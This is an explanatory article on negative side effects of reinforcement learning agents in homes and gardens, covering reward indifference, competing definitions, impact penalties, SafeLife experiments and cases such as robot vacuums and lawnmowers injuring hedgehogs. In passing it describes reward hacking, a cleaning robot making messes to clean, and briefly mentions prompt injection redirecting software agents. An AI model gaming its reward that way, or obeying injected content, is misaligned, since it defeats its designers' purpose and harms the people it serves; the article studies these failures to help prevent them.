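# Negative side effects of reinforcement learning agents in indoor and outdoor environments

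## How a reward leaves an agent indifferent to its surroundings

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The designer's rule for computing it, the reward function, defines the agent's objective. A negative side effect is an unwanted effect of the agent's actions beyond those its task calls for. For example, a robot fetching a parcel might scratch the door frame on the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists such effects among five practical research problems about accidents with machine learning systems, and several later papers build on its account.

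A robot that works in a house and its garden passes furniture, pets, wet floors, flower beds and gates, but its reward function will probably include terms for very few of them.

### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an RL agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose a robot carries recycling from the kitchen to an outdoor bin. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it still holds the recycling, and the condition of everything around it, such as a bed of seedlings outside the back door. The actions are moves in different directions. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they are called "Markov" because they depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In this example every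 move succeeds, so each probability is 0 or 1. The robot earns 10 for putting the recycling in the bin and loses 1 for every step.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole run of rewards, and the usual choice is the expected discounted sum, also called the expected return:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

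Here s is the starting state, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and E is the average over all randomness. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 1, the formula is a plain sum, which works for tasks that end. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It can differ considerably from the immediate reward. The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* gives the example of Sam, who decides each weekend whether to go to a party or relax. When Sam is sick, a party brings a reward of 2 and relaxing brings 0. But Sam recovers with probability 0.5 after relaxing and only 0.1 after a party, and healthy weekends are worth much more. With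 a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and the best choices afterwards, relaxing has an action value of 23.81 and the party 22.0, so the optimal policy is to relax when sick.

The recycling robot has a simpler choice between crossing the seedlings in 4 steps and taking the path around them in 6. Without discounting, the action value is 10 − 4 = 6 for setting out across the seedlings and 10 − 6 = 4 for setting out along the path, so the robot crushes the seedlings. Their condition is part of the state, but neither calculation includes it. The robot would take the path only if the reward function subtracted more than 2 for crushing them.

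| Route | Steps | Return | Return if crushing costs 1 | Return if crushing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the seedlings | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Along the path | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Discounting would not protect the plants, because it favors the route on which the agent receives the reward of 10 sooner. With γ = 0.9, the two returns are about 3.9 and 1.2, so the gap between them grows from 2 to about 2.6.

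### The indifference argument

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer wants it to move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

They argue that a designer with one task in mind writes a reward that concerns one aspect of a large environment. That reward has the same value whether or not the rest of the environment stays intact, so the designer has in effect expressed indifference to the rest. An agent that maximizes the reward compares actions only by their returns. Any difference in return therefore settles the choice, however small the difference and however large the damage, and the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". The recycling robot's advantage is 2. If the path took 5 steps instead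 of 6, the advantage would shrink to 1 and the robot would still crush the seedlings, whether the bed held twenty or two hundred.

Amodei and colleagues class side effects with the problems that come from a wrong objective, where harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives a test for this, which is whether the effect would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the given reward. The damage to the seedlings would still occur. A robot that tips over a flowerpot while it is still learning to steer might not do so under an optimal policy, and researchers treat such accidents separately, as a problem of safe exploration. More training can make side effects worse, because a fully trained recycling robot never strays onto the path, as a half-trained one sometimes does.

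Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested an indifferent agent in small grid worlds. In one, a household robot has to reach a purple door, but its operator has forgotten to mention the vase in the middle of the room. A robot that planned using only the specified reward broke the vase. The same kind of robot also failed in a second room, where a toy train ran on a track. Poor learning cannot explain the breakage, because these robots planned with a complete model of their world rather than learning by trial and error. However, the rooms were designed to provoke breakage, so the results don't show how often it would happen in real rooms.

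Indifference alone does no harm to things that are out of the way. If the seedlings grew on the far side of the garden, the same robot with the same reward would never touch them. Harm requires a conflict, in which the agent gains by using up or passing through something that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this conflict in a mathematical model of an abstract optimizer, not a trained RL agent. A person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum level, and the optimizer's objective covers only some of the attributes. Their first theorem shows that if the optimization settles on some state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still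 above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the floor for each attribute is zero, the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, utility rose, leveled off and then fell quickly, ending below its starting point whichever two attributes they put into the objective. A second theorem gives the condition under which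 the loss has no limit. Roughly, the available resources must not allow gains in some attributes to make up for an ever greater loss in another, and the floors must be low enough for that loss to happen.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a robot carrying a bag of recycling, since its task ends at the bin and it would gain nothing by trampling a second bed. Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) had already made the general claim in words: a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, quotes him and adds that this is not immediately obvious. The claim is likely to hold where the system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual highs or lows, but it may not hold where those variables need only reach plausible values. Delivering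 one bag requires only a plausible value, so for household agents it seems safer to rely on the weaker, local version of the argument, in which the things a reward omits are at risk where they stand in the agent's way.

### Why a list of vases falls short

Amodei and colleagues accept that penalizing the agent for breaking the vase works if someone worried about the vase in advance, but finding and penalizing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A robot moving a box could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot told to be as quick as possible. It should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. A list of penalties would therefore need exceptions, which would differ between indoor and outdoor environments.

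Amodei and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence. A complete description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. Shah and colleagues draw the same parallel and offer a reason why designers leave so much out. There are far more things a robot should not do than things it should do, and people easily forget wishes that the world already satisfies. For example, someone who has never seen a visitor walk through the seedlings is unlikely to think of forbidding it.

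A list also reflects the situations its author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who think of specific training scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behavior in them. The agent then meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. The recycling robot's reward could fail in this way even if nobody changed it. If its designer wrote it in February, when the bed was bare soil, the shortcut was the right route, but in May the same reward would lead the robot to crush the seedlings.

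According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), designers usually change the reward by hand, a little at a time, to steer the agent away from undesirable behavior. The paper calls an extensive definition of side effects "difficult at best". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* adds that these rounds of revision are often tedious and carry no guarantee for new situations. Each round takes some time in a simulator, and in a home the designer may not learn that the reward omits a side effect until something breaks.

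Even with a complete list, the designer must still decide how much each item counts. A designer who remembers the seedlings but sets the penalty for crushing them at 1 gets the same behavior as one who forgot them, since 5 is still more than 4. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is a theoretical study of a related problem, in which the agent's objective covers all the attributes that people care about. It finds that, under some conditions, some objectives of this kind still lead to catastrophic results, though this result does not show how likely a designer is to write one.

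Lists are still useful, and Amodei and colleagues insist that no general method would replace extensive testing or careful thought about how a particular system can fail. They also observe that side effects are similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture is probably as bad when a painting robot does it as when a cleaning robot does. They therefore look beyond single items to general remedies, such as penalizing any change to the environment.

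### Why disturbance is usually for the worse

Penalizing an agent for any change to its surroundings makes sense only if its side effects are mostly bad. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. The environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

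Shah and colleagues explain why this should hold for a home. By the time a robot arrives, people have long been acting there and have arranged the place to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a room that Alice crosses every day is evidence about Alice, since relatively few of the ways she could have moved around would have left it whole. Seedlings in a row are evidence that somebody sowed them. An agent whose reward omits the seedlings has no reason to favor changes that help them, and most ways of rearranging a seedbed would stop it growing.

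This is a claim about averages, so it allows for exceptions, and a home has plenty of them. Nobody wants a dripping tap, weeds among the vegetables, or recycling that is still in the kitchen because no one has taken it out. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery within ten steps. Alice wants the train to run, so a robot that leaves the battery where it found it fails her. Amodei and colleagues also accept that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

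Inferring what people value from what they have arranged also misses states that are valuable although nobody brought them about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. They think this gap matters little for household robots. It probably matters somewhat more for a robot that also works outdoors, where soil drainage and wild bees, for example, are mostly not the result of human planning.

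## What counts as a negative side effect

A household robot has many effects that nobody asked for. It uses electricity, flattens the carpet and treads on ants, and few owners would call all of this damage. Researchers have defined negative side effects in several ways, and their definitions classify some ordinary cases differently.

### Three definitions

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase, that is a side effect, because the robot could have gone around it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect.

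"Unnecessary" is harder to apply than it looks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. Taken literally, that objective makes breaking the vase necessary, since every other route is slower. The definition works only if the objective is to arrive, and speed is a preference that can give way. In practice, the paper leaves the decision to a trade-off. At each step the agent receives

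task reward − λ × deviation

Here the deviation measures how far the state of the world has moved from a baseline state chosen for comparison. The penalty weight λ sets how much the deviation counts against the task.

Suppose each broken object adds 1 to the deviation, the detour around the vase reduces reward by 2, and a two-egg omelette earns 10. With a penalty weight of λ = 3, breaking the vase avoids the loss of 2 but adds a penalty of 3, so the agent goes around it. The agent still makes the omelette, which earns 10 − 6 = 4. With λ = 1 the agent breaks the vase, and with λ = 6 it stops cooking. Any weight between 2 and 5 gives the right behavior in both tasks. But if the detour reduced reward by 6, no single weight would, even though the agent could still avoid the vase.

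*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to its intended effects when it operates in the open world. The paper explicitly includes side effects that the agent cannot avoid. An effect counts only if somebody minds it, and in the paper that person is usually the system's user.

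Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really care about. Economists use this term for harms that an activity imposes on others. On this view, an effect matters if it harms the interests of other agents, including people who did not buy the robot.

The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* describes a delivery robot that cannot avoid running over ants, and the definitions give different answers about whether this is a side effect. If every route outdoors has ants on it, crushing some is necessary for the delivery, so it is not a side effect by Krakovna's definition. For Saisubramanian and colleagues, it is an unavoidable side effect if the user minds about ants, and otherwise not a side effect. For Amodei and colleagues, the answer depends on whether ants have interests that count, which their paper does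 not discuss.

A test based only on the owner's wishes can overlook harm to other people too. For example, a robot might tip bottles into an outdoor bin at six in the morning and wake the neighbor but not its owner. Krakovna's definition also covers this case, provided the robot could have waited until nine.

Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *Negative side effects*, a handbook entry, that some proposed remedies depart from the original idea of a side effect as harm that the specification left out. These remedies mark safe areas in advance or add the avoidance of side effects as a second objective, which makes the effects part of the specification. They see the real challenge as an agent that gets no information about side effects, either in training or in operation. If a robot avoids seedlings because its designer marked the bed as forbidden, that is little evidence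 of how it would treat an unmarked bed.

### Failures of other kinds

Reward hacking and side effects can both come from a badly written objective, but in reward hacking the task itself goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an agent that finds an easy way to maximize its reward while defeating the designer's purpose. The same textbook section has the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for clearing up messes and might make new ones to clear up. A robot that cleans the floor properly but breaks a lamp on the way has done its task and caused a side effect.

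A robot still learning to mop a kitchen might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet, an example of unsafe exploration adapted from one that Amodei and colleagues set in an office. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) count only the effects of a fully trained policy as side effects, which excludes accidents like this one. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues are less strict, and include both what a clumsy agent does when it breaks everything around it and what a very capable one does when it uses up resources others need.

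Saisubramanian and colleagues do not count system failures or deliberate attacks as negative side effects. If a sprinkler valve jams open and floods a flower bed after the controller has ordered it to close, the valve needs replacing, and changing the reward would not help. If a burglar opens a door by sending false commands to its smart lock, the burglar intended that result, so it is not a side effect.

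Recent work on software agents makes similar distinctions, though the criteria sometimes differ. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user. It counts harmful behavior as unintended only if the instructions and surroundings were harmless, and it treats a mere lack of ability separately. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by the operator's intent, so it classes prompt injection, in which outside content redirects an agent, as unintentional harm because the operator meant well. By the same reasoning, the hijacked lock would count as an accident if judged by the owner's intent and as an attack if judged by the burglar's.

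### Puddles, hair and seagulls

Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. On the road, it may drive through puddles without slowing down and splash nearby pedestrians, because this is optimal if only travel time counts. The splashing is a negative side effect under all three definitions, as long as the pedestrians' wishes count as well as the passenger's.

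Their second case is a real accident. On January 3, 2015, a robot vacuum in Changwon, South Korea, sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was asleep on the floor, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). Paramedics freed her, and she lost several strands of hair but escaped serious injury. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* reported that the machine had apparently mistaken her hair for dust. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the vacuum a Roomba, but an update to Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) includes a statement from iRobot, the Roomba's maker, that the vacuum was not one of its models.

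The problem of a robot vacuum catching a sleeping woman's hair emerged only after deployment in Asia. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, and a test in a home where everyone sleeps in a bed would not have revealed the problem. Nothing in the reports suggests that a part broke or that the vacuum was an RL agent. It picked up what lay on the floor, as its makers intended, but it could have cleaned the room without touching the woman's hair.

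The seagull case is less clear. The start-up nuTonomy was already testing self-driving cars on public roads in Singapore when it began testing in Boston in January 2017, according to its *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2017). The cars had not encountered flocks of gulls in Singapore. The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* explains that a single gull was small enough for the cars to ignore, but they detected a dozen together as one large object. A flock standing in the street could therefore stop a car, and the quiet electric engine did not bother the birds. Engineers then programmed the cars to creep forward and startle them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Oil & Gas 360's *Seagulls*.

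The stationary car disturbed almost nothing, although Saisubramanian and colleagues call its behavior a side effect. It mainly failed at its own task, which delayed its passengers and anyone waiting behind. The solution disturbs the environment more than the stationary car did, at least for the gulls.

Two further cases involve people's opinions of the change. Suppose the recycling robot brushes dead leaves off the back step as it passes, and everyone is pleased. A penalty on every deviation would penalize the robot for this unnecessary change, although nobody has a reason to prevent it. Now suppose the only way to the bin crosses the lawn, and the robot's wheels leave faint tracks. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that a user may accept a system as it is after learning of a side effect and recognizing that it is unavoidable. The tracks are still a side effect by the definition Saisubramanian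 and colleagues use, even if the owner accepts them. If the owner shares the lawn with a neighbor, the neighbor may still object.

| Case | Unnecessary disruption? | Undesired and beyond the intended effects? | Harm to others' interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car splashes pedestrians | Yes, if it could slow down | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum catches a sleeper's hair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gulls halt a car | Hardly, since the car changes little | Yes, but it is mostly a task failure | Only through the delay |
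| Robot cannot avoid ants | No | Only if someone minds | Only if ants' interests count |
| Robot brushes leaves off the step | Yes, strictly speaking | No | No |
| Owner accepts unavoidable wheel tracks | No | Yes | Not if the owner alone is affected |

For a household robot, the externality definition seems the best guide to what matters, because it includes effects on neighbors and passers-by and excludes harmless changes. But it is also the hardest to turn into a formula. Amodei and colleagues concede that practical systems are far from modeling everyone's interests richly enough, which helps explain why much of the research measures disruption instead.

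### Wrong objective or missing knowledge

Researchers also disagree about what a side effect shows about the agent. Amodei and colleagues treat it as a sign of a wrong objective. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, similarly describe side effects as one class of threats from misaligned AGIs, which are AI systems with broad, human-like abilities and objectives that conflict with human values. Saisubramanian and colleagues agree that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, but they deny that every side effect shows misalignment. An agent with a legitimate objective can still cause one because it lacks knowledge or because the conditions it works in differ from those it was trained in (distribution shift). They also see no misalignment when a user knowingly accepts an unavoidable effect.

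A variant of the oracle test can help to decide whether a particular problem comes from the agent's objective or from missing information. The test is to consider whether the problem would remain if the agent had every relevant fact about the world but kept the same objective. A nuTonomy car blocked by gulls would get past them with its old objective, given the fact that gulls fly off when a car creeps toward them, so its problem was missing information. A car that minimizes travel time would still splash pedestrians even if it could predict the path of every drop, so its objective is at fault.

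Saisubramanian and colleagues nevertheless attribute the splashing to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for the undesirability of splashing people. The dispute is partly about what "missing knowledge" means. A reward function is supposed to express what people want, including that they do not want to be splashed. If "missing knowledge" includes such facts, then almost any wrong objective is a case of missing knowledge. The two groups also classify failures differently. Amodei and colleagues treat distribution shift as a separate problem, in which the objective is correct but the agent decides badly in unfamiliar conditions, and they would probably classify the case of the gulls this way.

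The difference affects how to fix the vacuum. If it was built to avoid people and failed to recognize one, better sensors or more varied training might have kept it away from the woman's hair. But if its objective covered only the dirt it removed, it would not have gone around her even if it had recognized her. The press reports do not show which was true, and quite possibly both were.

### Seven properties and the choice of remedy

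Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and exclusivity. Severity, avoidability and observability change the remedy most directly.

Side effects range in severity from those people can largely ignore to safety-critical ones, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. A safety-critical effect calls for withdrawing the system, redesigning its model and testing it extensively before it returns to service. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects lie in between. For these, a designer can keep the model and add a penalty, so that the agent adapts while still in use. Some methods limit how much task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects, an amount called the slack. These methods prioritize the task, so they do not suit safety-critical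 effects.

When a side effect is avoidable, the agent only needs to find another way to do the task. Otherwise, someone must decide how much harm the task is worth, which may mean comparing things measured in different units, such as minutes of delay and crushed plants. Saisubramanian and colleagues call splashing unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles, but this assumes that the car can only choose its route. If it can also slow down, it can avoid splashing. Whether an effect is avoidable therefore depends partly on which actions the designer gave the agent.

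Observability concerns what the agent can detect. A robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall without recognizing it as damage. If a person gives it feedback, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that lead to scratches. Without feedback, it needs much broader knowledge to recognize the damage.

Reversibility matters because people can sometimes repair a side effect instead of preventing it. Someone can repaint a marked wall, though perhaps not the robot that marked it, while a broken vase stays broken. Frequency and exclusivity matter more for whether people notice the effect. A robot that dirties rugs when it pushes boxes across them will do so constantly in a carpeted home but seldom in one with bare floors, so a designer who tests in the home with bare floors may miss the problem. Exclusivity is whether the effect prevents the agent from completing its task. If it does,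 the failure lowers the task reward and people notice it quickly, as they did with the gulls. But a robot that crushes seedlings on its way to the bin still delivers the recycling and scores well.

Side effects can be deterministic, always following from certain conditions, or stochastic, following only sometimes. In one of the paper's examples, a robot pushing a box may slip, and 20 percent of its slips scratch the wall. If it slipped on one push in ten, it would scratch the wall on 2 percent of pushes. A penalty of 50 per scratch would then reduce its reward by an average of 1 per push, which an RL agent can take into account like any other expected penalty. Discovering the problem is harder, since 50 test pushes would have about a 36 percent chance of producing no scratches. The paper compares ten methods for mitigating side effects and lists eight of them as handling deterministic effects.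 The other two don't distinguish between deterministic and stochastic effects, so none of the ten was aimed specifically at stochastic ones.

### Side effects on what people believe

All the cases so far involve physical changes or delays. Klassen and colleagues add epistemic side effects, which are changes to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. A robot can create a false belief by moving things without telling anyone. It can also leave people not knowing where something is, or reveal a harmful truth, such as plans for a surprise party. Standard MDP reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on beliefs, so the agent is also indifferent to what people believe.

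Klassen and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen, where an RL agent controls a robot that cooks a meal and leaves before a simulated person comes in. The person cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not seen what the robot did. Each action reduces the reward of whoever performs it by 1. At the end of its task, the modified robot receives an extra reward proportional to the return the person can then expect, given what the person has observed. They compared this robot with one that had an ordinary reward and one that wrongly assumed the person could see everything.

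The utensils started in one cupboard and the dishes in another. The ordinary robot put everything back in the utensil cupboard because this was faster, and a person looking for a dish lost 7 points by searching the wrong cupboard first. When the simulated person checked only one cupboard, they never finished their task. The modified robot lost an extra 4 points by returning each item to its original place, and the person lost none.

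In another test, a "Wet Floor" sign stood in the robot's way. Both comparison robots knocked it over, and the person, who could not see the water, slipped and lost 10. One of these robots assumed the person could see everything, including the wet floor, so it had no reason to protect the sign. The modified robot went around the sign, for a penalty of 2. It was also the only one to close a cupboard that held expired food. When the others left the door open, the person correctly learned that there was food inside, ate it and fell sick, losing 8 in all.

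These results show that the method can work in a tiny world with one simulated person, whose possible ways of acting the researchers wrote by hand. The modified robot avoids causing false beliefs only when they lower the person's expected return, so other false beliefs go unpenalized. Klassen and colleagues are unsure whether to always penalize these, since many parents, for instance, tell their children about the tooth fairy.

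## Why side effects are likely when one agent works indoors and outdoors

A mixed indoor-outdoor setting is a place where one agent acts on both sides of a building's walls, or controls what passes through them. The recycling robot works in such a setting, and so does a ventilation system that draws air in from the street. The argument that side effects are especially likely there has five premises:

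1. Larger and more varied surroundings contain more things that the reward omits.
2. The same action can be harmless on one side of the door and harmful on the other.
3. Air, heat, water and animals cross the boundary, so an action on one side has effects on the other.
4. Outdoors, the agent affects people and animals that never agreed to its task.
5. Outdoor conditions vary more than indoor ones, and training will not have covered all of them.

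The evidence comes partly from simulated RL agents and partly from real vacuums and lawnmowers, most of which do not use RL.

### More things to leave out

Suppose a robot works among 10 fragile things that its reward omits, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being on the robot's best route. The chance that at least one is on the route is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With 30 such things, it rises to about 45 percent. But a garden with three times as many fragile things as a kitchen may also have ten times the space, which would lower the chance for each one. The likelihood of side effects therefore depends on how crowded the route is as well as on how much the reward omits.

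*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a simulated world that can help test this. The world is a grid of living and dead cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbors. All other cells stay the same. Changing one cell can therefore affect distant parts of the grid many steps later.

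The agent moves through this grid and can create or remove life in adjacent cells. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 for each unwanted red cell it removes, and 1 for reaching the exit. It loses points if goal patterns break up or red cells return. Green patterns often stand beside the goals or are interwoven with them, but their survival does not affect the reward. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create new life at random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tests an impact penalty in SafeLife and contrasts this environment with older grid worlds that had one immediate side effect per level.

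Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the board after the agent has acted with a copy in which it never acted. They run both forward for 1,000 more steps and record how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other by moving green cells. Moving a cell d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the total, about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and each missing or extra cell adds 1. The agent never receives this score in training, because the purpose is to test whether it avoids damage it hasn't been told about.

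The first agents mostly did not avoid side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley trained them with a common RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximize the ordinary reward. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as the agents began to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task, but their side effects did not decrease further.

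In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied how side effects in SafeLife vary with the environment and the agent's ability. They divided each side effect score by the number of green cells on the undisturbed board. A score of 0 means no disturbance and 1 means the agent destroyed every green cell, so destroying four of seven green cells gives a score of about 0.57. The score can exceed 1 if the agent's actions make green life spread.

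The experiment compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and with an agent that acted at random. Every agent played 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty levels. To pass, it had to fill at least half of the goal cells and reach the exit within 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Training steps | Episodes passed | Average side effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
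| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 10% | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 68% | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |
| Random | none | 10% | 0.69 |

Every trained agent caused much less damage than the random one, but ability and safety were not clearly linked among the trained agents. An agent can cause little damage because it is stuck in a corner. The DQN with the least training had the lowest side effect score but passed only 4 percent of its episodes.

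Burden and colleagues sorted PPO's episodes by reward and found that side effects rose as the reward went from zero to about 40 percent of the maximum, then fell more slowly to a very low level at full reward. They suggest that agents do the most damage when they have only partly learned what to do. Longer episodes also tended to have more side effects, since the agent had more opportunities to disturb something.

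These results are evidence against a simple rule that more complex surroundings are worse. Burden and colleagues suggest that large environments with plenty of resources are easier to handle, and that damage is more likely where resources are scarce and close together. However, their experiment could not separate size from other factors. It had only two board sizes, 10 × 10 and 15 × 15, and the smaller boards could have no green cells. The agents could also see the whole board, unlike a robot at the back door, which cannot see behind the shed.

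For the recycling robot, a narrow passage lined with flowerpots is probably riskier than a wide lawn with the same number of pots. The results also suggest that a robot that has mastered the house but only half learned the garden might move around outside well enough to do damage, but not well enough to finish quickly and leave. This extrapolates from a grid world, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for real robots.

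### The same action on either side of the door

Emptying a bucket of water does no harm on a lawn but can ruin a wooden floor. An RL agent has a reason to treat the two places differently only if the reward differs between them. A designer who tests the agent outdoors may never notice that the reward has no term for wet floors.

One type of SafeLife level has a similar structure. The agent has to reach the exit, and two kinds of pattern are in its way. Yellow patterns are chaotic and grow back after a disturbance, but green ones are fragile and do not. Walking through either has much the same immediate effect, and only the later consequences differ. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that the green patterns are far easier to walk through, so an agent maximizing its reward will choose the route that does lasting damage. Outdoors, a robot might have the same choice between long grass, which slows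 it down but springs back, and a smooth seedbed.

Burden and colleagues give the example of a farm drone that sprays chemicals on crops. The spray could injure a person in the field, and the drone could not undo the injury.

In 2016, a family in Little Rock, Arkansas, had their Roomba set to start at 1:30 in the morning, according to KTRK's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). One night their puppy left waste in the living room, and the vacuum ran over it and kept cleaning. The owner warned others that this spreads the waste over floorboards, carpets and furniture legs. Saisubramanian and colleagues also discuss a case like this, though they place it in Florida. Such accidents are apparently not rare, as The Ringer (2016) quotes an iRobot spokesperson who told The Guardian, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot."

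Nothing in these reports suggests that the vacuum had learned its behavior by RL. Driving over the whole floor was a good way to clean it until the wheels and brushes got dirty, but after that it spread the mess. The dirtier floor was a failure at the vacuum's own task, so the dirty furniture legs fit the definition of a side effect better. A vacuum that stays indoors has this problem only when a pet has an accident, but a robot that also works in the yard could bring in mud or waste on any trip.

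Choosing 1:30 in the morning was sensible, since few people are walking around the house at that hour. But a night schedule has a drawback outdoors that the owner may not see.

### Animals and people who never agreed

Some owners run their robotic lawnmowers after sunset because it is convenient. European hedgehogs are active at night, their numbers are falling in several countries, and they increasingly live near people. To find out what happens when a mower encounters a hedgehog, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of mower into dead hedgehogs from rehabilitation centers. They did 216 tests, using hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions.

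No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected young animals under 200 grams at all, though some were small enough for the blades to pass over them. With larger hedgehogs, some models nudged the animal and turned away every time, while others drove over it and caused injuries ranging from small puncture wounds to disembowelment.

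In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests with 19 models, including some from the earlier study. A mower turned away before contact only once, and when the researchers repeated that test, the same mower drove over the hedgehog without cutting it. Models that were not in the earlier study generally did less harm. The researchers estimated that measuring a model's risk with confidence takes about 50 tests. They ran about 10 per model, so their results are better evidence that some mowers can injure hedgehogs than of which models are safest.

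The two studies differ on what makes a mower safe. The first found significantly less damage from mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive. The second, which pooled data from both rounds of tests, found no technical feature that reliably predicted injury. The risk was highest for animals about 7 centimeters tall.

Live hedgehogs do not reliably get out of a mower's way. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a mower without blades approached 50 of them and stopped at a safe distance. The most common response, at 43 percent, was to stand still with the snout tucked in, although the researchers had placed them in that position to begin with.

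These tests measured what happens in a collision, not how many hedgehogs mowers injure in real gardens. All 19 mowers in the later round relied on a collision sensor or on changes in the current to their wheel motors, and nothing suggests that any of them used RL. But an RL agent with the same sensors could not learn to steer around an animal that it detects only on contact, however large the penalty for hitting one. It might learn to mow by day instead, if its state included the time and someone reported the injuries to it.

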